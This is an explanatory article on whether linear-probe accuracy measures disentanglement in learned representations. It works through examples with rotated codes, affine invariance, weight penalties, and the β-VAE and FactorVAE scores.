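# Linear-probe accuracy as a measure of disentanglement, and where it misleads

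## Latent codes, factors of variation and linear probes

A disentangled representation is a numerical description of data that encodes different properties of an input, such as an object's position, colour and size, in separate parts. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), a review of metrics, lists the advantages researchers expect from such representations: better predictions on later tasks, a need for fewer training examples, easier interpretation and improved fairness. Researchers at first judged disentanglement by looking at pictures, but now they mostly compute scores. One of the simplest is the accuracy of a linear probe, a linear classifier or regressor trained to predict a known property from the representation. High accuracy is often treated as evidence of disentanglement, but the strength of that evidence depends on the definition of disentanglement,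 the representation and the test.

### Latent codes

A latent code is the vector a model assigns to an input, or the vector a generator turns into an output. A model's latent space is the space that contains its codes. For example, suppose a set of black images, each 64 pixels on a side, contains one small white square per image. Each image is a list of 4,096 numbers, but the images differ only in where the square is, so its horizontal position x and vertical position y, each running from 0 to 1, are enough to tell them apart. If the square is a quarter of the way across and three quarters of the way up, one model might assign the image the code (0.25, 0.75). Another might use x + y and x − y as its coordinates and assign the code (1.0, −0.5). Both codes locate the square exactly.

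An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses the input into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code. Training reduces the reconstruction error, so the code has to retain the information needed to rebuild the input. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each coordinate of the code, and the decoder receives a random draw from the resulting distributions. Training also penalises differences between these distributions and a standard normal distribution, which lets the decoder turn a fresh draw from the standard normal into a plausible image. Locatello and colleagues note in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) that most of the leading methods for learning disentangled codes without labels are VAEs with extra constraints on the encoder.

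A generative adversarial network (GAN) starts with a random vector, the latent code, which its generator turns into an image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, and training pushes the generator to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. A plain GAN has no encoder, so finding the code of an existing photograph means searching for a vector from which the generator reproduces it.

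### Factors of variation and the datasets that label them

A factor of variation is a property that varies across the data. Pixels mix such factors thoroughly. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, gave the example of a scene in which light sources, object shapes and surface materials interact, so that one object's shadow falls on another and creates the illusion of an edge where there is none. To check whether a code separates the factors, an experimenter needs to know their true values, and a handful of image datasets supply them:

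- dSprites has 737,280 black-and-white images of a square, an ellipse or a heart, which vary in shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position.
- 3D Shapes has 480,000 rendered images of an object in a room, which vary in floor, wall and object colour, in the object's size and shape, and in viewing angle.
- MPI3D shows an object on a robot arm, in both rendered and photographed versions of about a million images each, with seven factors that include the arm's two angles and the camera height.
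- CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "eyeglasses", "smiling" or "young".

dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D contain every combination of their factor values exactly once, which makes the factors statistically independent. Nobody arranged the faces in CelebA that way, and its attributes occur together as often as they happened to in the photographs. Carbonneau and colleagues regard this as the normal condition of real data. In pictures of fruit, they point out, type and colour are different concepts, yet the type largely predicts the colour.

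### Training and scoring a linear probe

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio wanted to see what happens inside an image classifier from one layer to the next, and they compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison holds only if training the probe doesn't alter the weights that produce the code. The experimenter therefore freezes the model, computes a code for every image and stores the codes with their labels.

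For a code h and a factor with several possible values, Alain and Bengio's probe computes softmax(Wh + b), which is one weighted sum of the coordinates per value, rescaled into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct value a low probability. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and a bad score reflects the code and the amount of data more than the luck of the training run. If the factor has only two values, the probe reduces to a hyperplane, a flat boundary w·h + b = 0 with one predicted value on each side. Two groups of codes are linearly separable if some hyperplane has one group entirely on one side and the other group entirely on the opposite side. For a continuous factor such as position, the probe is an ordinary linear regression.

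The score has to come from examples that the probe did not see in training, so the experimenter splits the codes into a training set and a test set, often with a validation set for choosing settings. Testing on unseen examples matters more as codes get longer. Alain and Bengio studied networks in which some early layers have a few million features, enough for a probe to fit even random labels, and recommended reducing the number of features before fitting a probe.

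Probe accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. It needs a baseline. If 5% of faces wear a hat, a probe that always answers "no hat" scores 95%. For lopsided labels many researchers therefore report the AUC, or AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing earns 0.5 however rare the attribute. For continuous factors the usual figure is

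R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. A perfect probe reaches 1, and one that always predicts the mean gets 0. On held-out data the value can fall below zero. A factor is linearly decodable if a probe predicts it well by whichever of these measures applies.

Linear-probe accuracy measures how well a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, not how much information the layer holds. Alain and Bengio placed probes along ResNet-50, a network that other researchers had trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The probe's validation error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell at nearly every block. Yet no layer can add information about the class, since each one computes its output from the layer before (the data processing inequality).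 The later layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal printout of the image file. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion much faster from the photograph.

They also suggested that one could probe for things other than the classes a network had learned, and phrased the general question as whether a given part of the model contains "any information about" a particular factor. That question is broader than what a linear probe can test. A linear probe detects only information that can be decoded linearly, so a low score is compatible with a code that holds the factor in another format.

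### What "disentangled" has meant

Bengio, Courville and Vincent did much to fix the current meaning of "disentanglement". In their review, they argued that the factors behind real data tend to change independently of one another, and only a few at a time, so a good representation should separate them. They distinguished this from invariance. A feature that is invariant to lighting discards information about the lighting, which works for recognising faces but not for judging the time of day. Since nobody can know in advance which factors a later task will need, they advised separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as possible. They left open how to turn that advice into a training objective.

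Bengio came closer to a test in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), which defines a representation as disentangling the factors if a simple transformation, for instance a linear one, can predict them from it, "ideally a transformation that only depends on a few elements of the representation". Linear-probe accuracy measures how well a linear transformation predicts the factors, but not how many elements it depends on. In the example of the white square, horizontal position is a linear function of either code, but it depends on a single element only in the code (x, y). The early experiments that Bengio cites also looked at single elements. In a model trained on Amazon customer reviews, for example, some hidden units responded mainly to the type of product and others mainly to whether the review was favourable.

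The second half has, if anything, become the more prominent one. Locatello and colleagues treat as key the idea that each factor occupies just a few dimensions of the representation. *Disentangled Representation Learning*, a survey by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), recognises two definitions. One is intuitive and along these lines. The other comes from group theory and treats factors as families of transformations, such as shifts or rotations, that each act on their own part of the code. Carbonneau and colleagues found no universally accepted definition and broke the idea down into separately measurable properties.

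Modularity is the degree to which each coordinate carries information about at most one factor. For factors x and y, the code (x, y) is perfectly modular, while (x + y, x − y) is entangled because each coordinate depends on both factors. Compactness, which some authors call completeness, is the degree to which each factor is carried by few coordinates, ideally one. A code is axis-aligned if every factor has its own coordinate or coordinates. Explicitness is how easily a simple predictor can recover the factors from the whole code, regardless of which coordinates carry them. Some authors use "disentanglement" for modularity alone.

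Not everyone wants all of these properties. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of an object's rotation angle θ. As a single number, θ jumps from 2π back to 0 when the object completes a full turn, whereas the pair (sin θ, cos θ) changes smoothly, so the less compact code is better. A single number is also unlikely to be enough to represent a facial expression.

Probe accuracy is a measure of explicitness in which the "simple predictor" must be linear. This matters because explicitness and modularity do not always rise and fall together. Ridgeway and Mozer scored them separately in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018), on a type of VAE with an adjustable weight, β, on the penalty that pulls codes towards the normal distribution. As they raised β, modularity improved and explicitness got worse, so tuning β by probe accuracy would have favoured less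 modular codes. The trade-off is not universal. Of the three training losses they compared on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys, their own scored best on both measures.

### "Untangled" in neuroscience

The similar term "untangling" has its own history in vision research, where it means making the representations of different objects linearly separable. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, considered all the activity patterns that one object can produce across a population of neurons as its pose, position, size and lighting change. They called this set the object's manifold. In the retina, the manifolds of two faces are like two sheets of paper crumpled together. They never cross, so the information needed to tell the faces apart is present, but no hyperplane can separate them. On this account, the visual system's job is to untangle the manifolds until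 a hyperplane can separate them.

Their evidence came from linear classifiers, which could read an object's category from about 200 neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, despite changes in the object's position and size. Non-linear classifiers did not do substantially better. The linear classifiers failed on a simulated population of equal size from V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

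Being untangled in this sense is a property of the whole population, and DiCarlo and Cox stated that invariance in single neurons is not the goal. They simulated two late-stage populations that both separated two faces. In one, every neuron responded only to identity, and all information about pose was lost. In the other, which they preferred, each neuron was sensitive to identity but also to position, size and viewpoint, and a linear read-out could recover the pose as well as the face. Their preferred code is untangled, but it is entangled by the definitions above because each of its coordinates depends on several factors.

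Linear separability has remained a goal in neuroscience. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* still treats it as the key aim of visual processing, and *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* applies the idea to artificial networks. Terminology has been less consistent. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, write that accurate linear read-out is possible only when manifolds are "disentangled", by which they mean roughly what DiCarlo and Cox meant by "untangled". In machine learning, Zhang and Shen (2022), in *i-MAE*, trained a network on blends of two photographs and used linear layers to split the blended code in two. They described the result as linear disentanglement, although they had separated one image from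 another rather than the factors within an image.

### Current usage

Recent work still conflates linear separability with disentanglement. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, call linear separability a "key theoretical requirement" for disentangled representations. Their method reserves a block of coordinates for each class and penalises activity outside that block. To verify the requirement, they trained a linear probe and, for comparison, a small non-linear network on frozen features from their model and from an ordinary classifier.

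| Training labels | Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ordinary classifier | 77.38% | 77.34% |
| Clean | CCAR | 78.16% | 78.20% |
| 90% noise | Ordinary classifier | 61.28% | 66.36% |
| 90% noise | CCAR | 73.18% | 76.20% |

With noisy labels the gap between the models is wide, and Samanta and colleagues reasonably conclude that CCAR's features stay easier to separate. With clean labels, the linear probe puts the two models less than one percentage point apart. This result fits the proposed requirement less well, because the ordinary classifier is their example of an entangled representation. Other measurements support that description. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, about 11% of the classifier's features are inactive for a typical image, against about 58% for CCAR, and its features correlate diffusely, while CCAR's correlate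 in neat blocks. The class is the only factor tested, so the experiment provides little evidence about separating several factors from one another.

The software for analysing latent codes in *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) reports disentanglement and predictability separately. Its disentanglement metrics examine how factors map onto individual dimensions, while its predictability measures use probes that range from linear models to multilayer networks. The team applied it to codes of electrical recordings and scans of the heart from UK Biobank, a large British health study. For the PQ interval, a timing measurement in the heartbeat, the codes of the recordings did better than those of the scans on both disentanglement and predictability. For pulmonary hypertension, a rare diagnosis in that dataset, accuracy was high for every probe because most people do not have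 the disease, and only the AUROC showed that the scans carried more information about the diagnosis.

That software can report high predictability and low disentanglement for the same code without contradiction. A reader who sees only a high linear-probe score has a harder time working out what it implies about the code.

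## What linear decodability settles and what it leaves open

Researchers seldom write out the reasoning that leads from probe accuracy to disentanglement. It has three steps:

1. In a disentangled code, each factor has its own direction.
2. A hyperplane perpendicular to that direction therefore separates the factor's values.
3. So if a linear probe predicts the factor accurately, the code is disentangled.

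Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, find that much of the work that uses probes relies on a similar inference, namely that if a probe can decode a factor, the model has learned that factor as an axis of its representation. They conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation.

The argument goes wrong at its conclusion, which reverses the conditional. At best, the first two steps show that disentangled codes have high accuracy, not that codes with high accuracy are disentangled. High accuracy is evidence that a code hasn't lost the factor or folded it up so badly that no hyperplane can separate its values. It could also be good evidence of disentanglement if entangled codes rarely achieved it, but a large family of them scores exactly as well as the disentangled code, so accuracy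 can't distinguish among these codes.

A factor may also lack a single direction of its own. Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, point out that a code needs at least two dimensions to continuously represent a cyclic factor, such as a rotation angle or a hue. In three dimensions, the order of rotations matters too. Turning an object 90 degrees about the x axis and then 90 degrees about the y axis leaves it facing a different way than making the same turns in the opposite order. For this reason, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, hold that no code can separate rotations about the x, y and z axes into independent parts.

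### Affine maps leave the best score unchanged

Let c be a code and let c' = Ac + b be a second code, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a shift. A probe on c computes w·c + k, with weights w and bias k. For the second code, choose the weights w' = A⁻ᵀw (the transposed inverse of A, times w) and the bias k' = k − w'·b. Then

w'·c' + k' = wᵀA⁻¹(Ac + b) + k − wᵀA⁻¹b = w·c + k.

The two probes give the same output for every input. Conversely, any probe w' on the second code has an equivalent probe w = Aᵀw' on the first. Linear probes can therefore make the same predictions from either code, so the best attainable accuracy, AUC and R² are identical. For a factor with several values, the same substitution applies to each row of the probe's weight matrix.

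The derivation places no limit on how thoroughly A mixes the coordinates. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding result for fitted probes. A linear predictor trained by maximum likelihood without a penalty makes the same predictions from a disentangled code as from any invertible linear mixture of it.

The same freedom exists inside a network. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows that when a linear layer follows a hidden layer, multiplying the hidden code by an invertible matrix D and the linear layer's weights by D⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds a converse for the last layer. If two models produce identical output scores for every input, an affine map connects their final-layer codes, provided that the codes span the whole space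 and the output matrices have full rank. A model's outputs therefore do not determine the axes of its final code, and neither do the predictions of a linear probe, which is one more linear output layer.

### Two codes for the white square

Suppose the white square's position is now measured from the centre of the image, and that x and y are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. One code stores them on separate coordinates, as (x, y). Another rotates this code by 45 degrees and stores ((x + y)/√2, (y − x)/√2).

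The task is to tell whether the square is in the left or right half of the image, which the sign of x determines. On the first code, a probe with weights (1, 0) outputs x. On the rotated code, the formula above gives weights (1/√2, −1/√2), and the output is again x. Both probes score 100%, as do the corresponding probes for the sign of y.

With only one coordinate, the classifier scores 75%. The sign of x + y matches the sign of x unless y has the opposite sign and the larger magnitude. The signs of x and y differ for half the images, and y has the larger magnitude in half of those, so the classifier is wrong for a quarter of the images. No classifier with only this coordinate can do better, even a non-linear one, because x is always at least as likely to share the sign of x + y as not. The same limit applies to the other coordinate by symmetry.

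| Code | Sign of x, full probe | Sign of x, best single coordinate | R² for x, full probe | R² for x, best single coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 10° | 100% | 96% | 1 | 0.97 |
| Rotated by 45° | 100% | 75% | 1 | 0.5 |

The full probe's results are the same in every row. Only the single-coordinate results change with the rotation, and metrics that examine coordinates one by one are highly sensitive to it. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) note in *DCI-ES* that an evenly mixed code of this kind gets their worst possible disentanglement score, 0, although a linear probe recovers its factors perfectly.

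### Weight penalties break the exact equality

The derivation assumes that the probe may use any weights, but experimenters often penalise large weights to reduce overfitting. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. Changing w to A⁻ᵀw can change either penalty, so a penalised probe may perform differently on the two codes. For example, if A shrinks a coordinate to a tenth of its size, the matching weight has to be ten times larger, which makes its ridge penalty a hundred times larger. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, state the invariance for a loss that includes a ridge penalty, but it holds exactly only when the penalty is zero.

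The choice of ridge penalty can change a linear probe's score considerably. When Kutluozen and colleagues predicted object positions from an untrained vision network, a fixed penalty gave an average R² of 0.33, and choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised it to 0.66. The network's features had low variance, so accurate prediction required large weights, which the fixed penalty suppressed.

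A rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared weights, so a ridge probe cannot distinguish the two codes for the white square. A lasso probe might, because the absolute values of the weights add up to 1 for (1, 0) and about 1.41 for (1/√2, −1/√2). Lachapelle and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 100 correlated factors, of which only five affected the label in the sparsest case. One code held the factors themselves and the other held a random rotation of them. With 25 training examples, the lasso reached an R² above 0.5 on the unrotated code, while the lasso on the rotated code and ridge regression on either code stayed close to zero. The lasso needed 50 examples to reach its best result on the unrotated code and 150 on the rotated one. Ridge regression performed the same on both.

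Ng's *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* gives a theoretical reason to expect an advantage. With a lasso (L1) penalty, the number of examples that logistic regression needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. A rotation can remove that benefit by making nearly every coordinate slightly relevant. A lasso probe trained on little data can therefore provide some evidence of axis alignment, but the test is fragile. In Lachapelle and colleagues' simulation, the advantage shrank when the label depended on most of the factors, and all the methods performed similarly once they had enough examples.

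### Low scores for well-separated codes

The second step of the argument, that a hyperplane separates the factor's values, depends on which values the experimenter wants to separate. Suppose one coordinate perfectly stores the square's horizontal position u, which is again uniform on −1 to 1, and the label is "near the centre", meaning |u| < 0.5. In one dimension, a hyperplane is a single threshold. The best rule (or its mirror image) puts the threshold at −0.5 and calls everything to the right "near". That is correct for the left quarter of the range and the middle half but wrong for the right quarter, so the accuracy is 75%.

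A probe trained in the usual way would do even worse. The labels are symmetric about zero, so the cross-entropy is lowest when the weight on u is zero, which leaves accuracy at chance, about 50%, and the AUC at exactly 0.5. A linear probe on the same coordinate can reach 100% accuracy for "left or right", an R² of 1 for the position itself, and 100% accuracy for "left, centre or right". The original task was hard only because it put the two ends of the range under one label. When the three labels have the scores −u, 0.5 and u, the correct label always has the largest score.

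Nonlinear scales cause the same kind of error. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) consider two independent factors, uniform on −1 to 1, and a code that stores the 15th power of each on its own coordinate. Each coordinate depends on only one factor and determines it completely. But the 15th power is almost zero over most of the range, so the best linear prediction of either factor has an R² of only 93/289, or about 0.32. The code received the same score from SAP, a metric built on linear fits to single coordinates. A linear probe for the sign of either factor would score 100%.

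The smooth code (sin θ, cos θ) for an angle θ has the same problem. If all angles are equally common, the best linear prediction of θ from this code has an R² of 6/π², or about 0.61. If the probe is trained to predict sin θ and cos θ instead, the R² is 1. A low score is therefore a reason to try another encoding of the label, or a non-linear probe.

### What a perfect score establishes

Mathematical work on disentanglement concerns how closely a code c matches the vector z of true factors. Lachapelle and colleagues call c disentangled if c = DPz, where the permutation matrix P reorders the factors and the invertible diagonal matrix D rescales them. This is recovery up to permutation and rescaling. For the white square, (x, y) and (−3y, 2x) are both disentangled codes.

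Recovery up to an affine map is weaker and requires only c = Az + b for some invertible A. The rotated code meets this condition but not the stricter one. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) lists a further class, where each coordinate is a smooth invertible function of a single factor. Such a code can be perfectly modular and still be hard for a linear probe to decode, much like the code of 15th powers.

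A linear probe for continuous values can test affine recovery. If R² is 1 for every factor, the factors z and the code c satisfy z = Wc + k for some matrix W and vector k. When the code has as many coordinates as there are factors, and no factor is a linear function of the others, W is invertible, so c = W⁻¹(z − k) is an affine map of the factors. The probe cannot test whether that map is only a permutation with rescaling, because every invertible W gives the same R². Joshi and colleagues make the same point about linear-probe R². Eastwood and colleagues also require perfect modularity and compactness scores to infer recovery up to permutation and sign.

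Perfect classification accuracy does not show that a code preserves a square's exact position. If the code stores only the signs of x and y, a linear probe can tell left from right and top from bottom with 100% accuracy, but the code has lost the square's position within each quarter of the image.

For many models, the theory also guarantees no more than affine recovery. Lachapelle and colleagues cite a proof by Roeder and colleagues that several common training methods, including classification, contrastive learning and next-word prediction, determine a representation only up to an invertible linear map. Stronger guarantees need stronger assumptions about the data. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) first proves that the latent variables in its model can be recovered up to a fixed transformation of each one and an invertible matrix A. Excluding certain distributions, roughly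 those in which only the mean varies, often reduces A to a permutation.

### Whether a rotated code is entangled

The rotated code is entangled by Lachapelle and colleagues' definition, and it is not modular either, because changing its first coordinate moves the square diagonally. That coordinate can't be labelled "horizontal position", and anyone who edited it to move the square sideways would also move it up or down. Rotation also matters in practice, since a sparse predictor in the lasso experiment needed three times as many examples to reach its best result on rotated factors.

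Higgins and colleagues define disentanglement in terms of transformations instead of coordinates. Their example is a grid world with one object that can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour. When the object leaves the grid, it reappears on the opposite side. Each kind of change forms a group, a set of transformations that one can combine and undo. A code is disentangled with respect to these groups if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which changes under only one group. Higgins and colleagues explicitly accept any rotation of the axes, so the subspaces need not line up with the coordinates.

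By that standard, the rotated code for the white square is disentangled. Increasing x moves the code along the direction (1, −1), and increasing y moves it along (1, 1). Each direction spans a subspace, and changing the other factor does not change the code's component in it. The same is true of every invertible affine map of (x, y), where the directions are the columns of A.

One argument for this view is that the choice of axes often doesn't affect what a model does, as the results on equivalent output layers show. The choice does affect how a model learns, though. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) objects to measures that ignore all invertible linear maps, on the grounds that neural network training is sensitive to such maps. These measures also ignore scale, so they give equal weight to matches in directions where codes vary most and in directions where they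 barely vary.

On the subspace view, whether a code is disentangled depends on how one divides up the transformations. A code with one subspace for colour and another for position is disentangled if all movement counts as one group, but entangled if horizontal and vertical movement count as separate groups. The axis-based view similarly depends on the choice of factors. If the experimenter had labelled the square's position along the two diagonals, the rotated code would be the axis-aligned one. The statistics of the data can sometimes favour one choice of factors. In the example, x and y are independent, but x + y and y − x are not, because x + y reaches its maximum only in a corner, where y − x is zero.

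In practice, the dispute matters most for claims about individual coordinates. Rotating a code can make "coordinate 7 is the person's age" false, but it doesn't change whether some direction in the code tracks age. A full linear probe can support only the second claim.

A stricter version of the symmetry-based definition also requires every transformation to act on its subspace as a matrix. For the grid world, Higgins and colleagues place each factor on a circle, so that one step to the right rotates the point by a fixed angle. They call this a linear disentangled representation, but "linear" describes how the code changes, not how well a linear probe can predict the factors. On a fine grid, a linear regression from such a code to the column number has an R² of only about 0.6. A probe that treats each column as a separate class can still reach 100% accuracy, because a straight line can separate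 any point on a circle from the others.

Labelled images alone are not enough to test this definition, so Tonnaer and colleagues use images connected by known transformations. They first search for each factor's subspace, so rotating the axes does not affect the result. They then apply the inverse transformation to each code and measure how widely the results scatter. A perfect code has zero scatter. None of the standard VAE methods they tried did well, even those with good scores on older metrics, while models trained on a limited number of labelled transformations did much better. Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020), in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, likewise found that standard VAEs do not generally learn linear disentangled representations.

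A linear probe comes much closer to testing disentanglement if factors may occupy subspaces instead of single axes. If a code for the white square has two coordinates and a probe reaches an R² of 1 for both x and y, the code is disentangled in the general symmetry-based sense. With even one extra coordinate, a perfect score no longer guarantees this. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give the example of a code with coordinates z₁, z₁²⁵ + z₂²⁵ and z₂. A linear probe predicts both factors perfectly from the first and third coordinates, but the second changes with both factors, so no division of the space into subspaces can separate them.

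## The β-VAE score: guessing which factor was held fixed

An ordinary linear probe predicts a factor's value from a single code. In the best-known disentanglement score based on a linear classifier, the classifier instead predicts which factor was held fixed. Its input is a summary of many pairs of images, where both images in each pair share the value of that factor. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced this score in *β-VAE*, along with the β-VAE itself, a VAE whose penalty has an adjustable weight β. They wanted a number for comparing models and choosing β.

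### How the score works

With K factors, one training example for the classifier takes four steps:

1. Choose one of the K factors at random, for instance size.
2. Draw two sets of factor values that agree on size and are otherwise independent, and generate an image from each.
3. Encode both images, using the mean that the encoder outputs, and take the absolute difference between the two codes in each coordinate.
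4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for L pairs and average the differences. The result is a vector with one number per coordinate, and its label is "size".

After collecting many such examples, the experimenter trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the vector. The β-VAE score is the classifier's accuracy on new examples. The implementation in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) averages 64 pairs per example, trains a logistic regression on 10,000 examples, and tests it on 5,000.

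For the white square, suppose again that x and y are independent and uniform between −1 and 1 and that the code is (x, y). Two independent draws from this range differ by 2/3 on average. If the pairs share x, the averaged vector is close to (0, 2/3), and if they share y, it is close to (2/3, 0). A linear classifier separates the two cases easily. Averaging matters because two unrelated draws differ by less than 0.1 about 10% of the time, so a small difference in a single pair is weak evidence that the pair shares a factor.

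Higgins and colleagues chose a linear classifier because of its low capacity. A powerful classifier might untangle a mixed code itself, and the score could then be high even though the encoder hadn't separated the factors. They also used differences between codes, rather than the codes themselves, so that the classifier's input would depend less on the particular images drawn.

The procedure as a whole is not linear, however, because it takes an absolute value in each coordinate before applying the classifier. Rotating the code can therefore change the β-VAE score, unlike the best accuracy of an ordinary probe. If the code for the white square rotates by 10 degrees, pairs that share x give average differences of about 0.12 and 0.66, and pairs that share y give 0.66 and 0.12, which are still easy to tell apart. At 45 degrees, both kinds of pair give 0.47 in each coordinate, so the classifier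 does no better than chance.

| Code | Ordinary probe, sign of x | β-VAE score |
|---|---|---|
| (x, y) | 100% | 100% |
| Rotated by 10° | 100% | 100% |
| Rotated by 40° | 100% | 100% |
| Rotated by 45° | 100% | 50% |

In this two-factor example, the score detects mixing only when the factors are mixed equally. At 40 degrees each coordinate depends heavily on both factors, but the score is still perfect because the first coordinate always changes less than the second when x is fixed and more when y is fixed.

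An ordinary probe needs only labelled images, while the β-VAE score needs pairs of images that share the value of one factor while all the others vary independently. Such pairs are easy to find in dSprites but not in CelebA.

### The original results

Higgins and colleagues created the dSprites images for this experiment and used every factor except shape, so guessing among the remaining four would score 25%. As a check, they also trained ordinary linear classifiers to predict the values of all five factors. Guessing those values would give an average accuracy of about 12%.

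| Code | β-VAE score | Ordinary linear classifier, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True factor values | 100% | – |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.23% | 43.04% |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% | 40.03% |
| PCA | 84.9% | 41.25% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% | 28.60% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58% | 21.77% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% | – |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% | 20.39% |
| ICA | 42.03% | 30.54% |

DC-IGN receives some supervision about the factors during training. InfoGAN is a GAN trained so that another network can recover part of the latent code from the image. PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions along which the pixels vary most, and ICA (independent component analysis) looks for directions that are statistically independent. Both are linear transformations of the pixels, and in this comparison each produced a code with ten coordinates.

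These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the simple baselines are still informative. PCA does not model objects or positions, yet it scored 84.9%, well above InfoGAN and the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues had argued that the components found by PCA and ICA do not generally line up with the factors. If PCA's components were misaligned here, a code that mixes the factors can still score well. If they happened to line up, the dataset was so simple that a high score is little evidence of a model's ability to discover factors. Either way, a new model's score on these images is more informative when compared with PCA's 85% than with the 25% expected from guessing.

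With the ordinary linear classifiers, the gap between PCA and the β-VAE was even smaller, averaging 1.79 percentage points. For position alone, PCA did better, with about 60% accuracy for each direction, compared with 52% and 50% for the β-VAE. Higgins and colleagues acknowledged that this second test does not measure disentanglement directly. ICA scored slightly below an untrained VAE on one of the two tests and well above it on the other.

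Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model from different random starting points, evaluated each copy three times and based the reported scores on the top half of the thirty results. They discarded the lower half to exclude training runs that had diverged, but this also hid how often a model did badly.

### Three objections

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, raised three objections to the score. The first was that it depends on how the linear classifier is trained. Using the same optimiser as Higgins and colleagues, they varied the number of classifier training steps on a single trained β-VAE. The score kept rising with more steps, although the latent code never changed. They settled on 10,000 steps, partly because one evaluation already took around half an hour on a GPU.

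Their second objection was that a linear classifier can identify a factor even when it corresponds to a combination of coordinates. The rotated codes above show one form of this problem. Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed another, with three factors and three coordinates. Each coordinate copies one factor half the time and a different factor the other half, so no coordinate belongs to a single factor. Fixing a factor reduces the average difference from 0.67 to 0.5 in the two coordinates that sometimes copy it. Each factor affects a different pair of coordinates, so the classifier can identify which one was fixed, and the code scored 99.67%.

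The third objection, which Kim and Mnih considered the most important, is that a model can score 100% after disentangling only K − 1 of the K factors. They found this in a β-VAE trained on dSprites, which used three coordinates for horizontal position, vertical position and size but ignored orientation. It got a perfect score when shape was left out, as in the original experiment.

The classifier can identify the missing factor by elimination. Suppose all the factors are uniform between −1 and 1, each captured factor has its own coordinate, and d is the average absolute difference in that coordinate within pairs. Then d is 0 if the pairs share that factor and about 2/3 otherwise. A linear classifier computes a number, called a logit, for each factor and predicts the factor with the largest logit. Let the logit be −10d for each captured factor and a constant −1 for the missing one.

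| Factor the pairs share | Logit of that captured factor | Logits of other captured factors | Logit of missing factor | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A captured factor | 0 | about −6.7 | −1 | The captured factor |
| The missing factor | – | about −6.7 | −1 | The missing factor |

Every prediction is correct, although the code contains no information about the missing factor. An ordinary probe for that factor's value would do no better than chance. This works for only one missing factor, because two missing factors would produce the same vectors. If a code captures three of five factors and the classifier always guesses the same one whenever either of the other two was held fixed, it is right 80% of the time.

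### The FactorVAE score

Kim and Mnih proposed a replacement, now usually called the FactorVAE score after the model they introduced in the same paper. It also tests whether a classifier can identify the fixed factor, but it gives the classifier much less to work with:

1. Choose a factor and a value for it, and generate a batch of images that all have this value while the other factors vary.
2. Encode the images and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
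3. Find the coordinate with the lowest variance in the batch, and record its index together with the factor.

The classifier is a majority vote. For each coordinate, it predicts the factor that was most often held fixed when that coordinate had the lowest variance. The FactorVAE score is the accuracy of these predictions, and random guessing scores 1/K. Coordinates that barely respond to the image would distort the vote, so Kim and Mnih removed them first. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* excludes coordinates with a variance below 0.05.

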